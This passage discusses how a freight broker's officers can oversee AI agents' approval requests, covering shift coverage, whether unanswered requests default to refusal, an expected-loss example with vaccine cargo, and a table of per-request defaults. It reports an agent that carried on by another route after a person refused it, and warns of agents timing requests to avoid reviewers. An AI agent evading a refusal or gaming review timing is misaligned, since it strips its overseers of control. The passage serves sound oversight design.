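If all four officers work the same six hours and the agents work around the clock, three-quarters of requests may arrive when nobody is on duty. Staggered shifts would keep one officer available at all hours. But at five requests an hour, the average wait for an answer would be an hour, compared with 20 minutes when all four share a queue.

When nobody answers a request, the usual default should be refusal, because otherwise an agent could get approval by asking when no reviewer is available. When Anthropic's coding agent runs with no person available to ask, repeated refusals by the automated check end the run. OpenAI's system reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. This distinction is useful because an unanswered request should stay open, unlike a refused one. Even a clear refusal may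 not stop an agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. While a request is pending, the broker's systems should block the outcome, not just the particular action.

Refusal can also do harm. Willison (2026) describes an agent that discovered its computer had been compromised, but the automated check blocked the command meant to clean it up. Suppose the broker has $300,000 of vaccines in transit when the refrigeration unit fails at night, and the only lorry nearby belongs to a haulier the officers have not approved. Waiting until morning carries a 60 per cent chance of losing the cargo, an expected loss of $180,000. Moving it to the nearby lorry carries a 5 per cent chance, an expected loss of $15,000. Refusing by default would therefore cost the broker $165,000 more on average than moving the cargo.

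Officers can prepare for such cases by setting a different default for each kind of request.

| Request | Default if nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a three-year contract | Refuse | The offer will usually still be open tomorrow |
| Raise an approval limit | Refuse | The broker loses little by waiting |
| Suspend an agent that criminals may control | Go ahead | An officer can restore its access |
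| Move cargo from a failed lorry | Go ahead, up to a set cost | Waiting may destroy the cargo |

An emergency permission should require evidence that the agent does not control, such as a reading from the lorry's temperature sensor. It should allow only the steps needed to prevent the damage, and an officer should review those steps the next morning. It should not cover emergencies that an agent creates by asking late. If an agent has had a haulier's offer for a week and requests approval an hour before it expires, the default should still be refusal, and an officer should find out why the agent waited.
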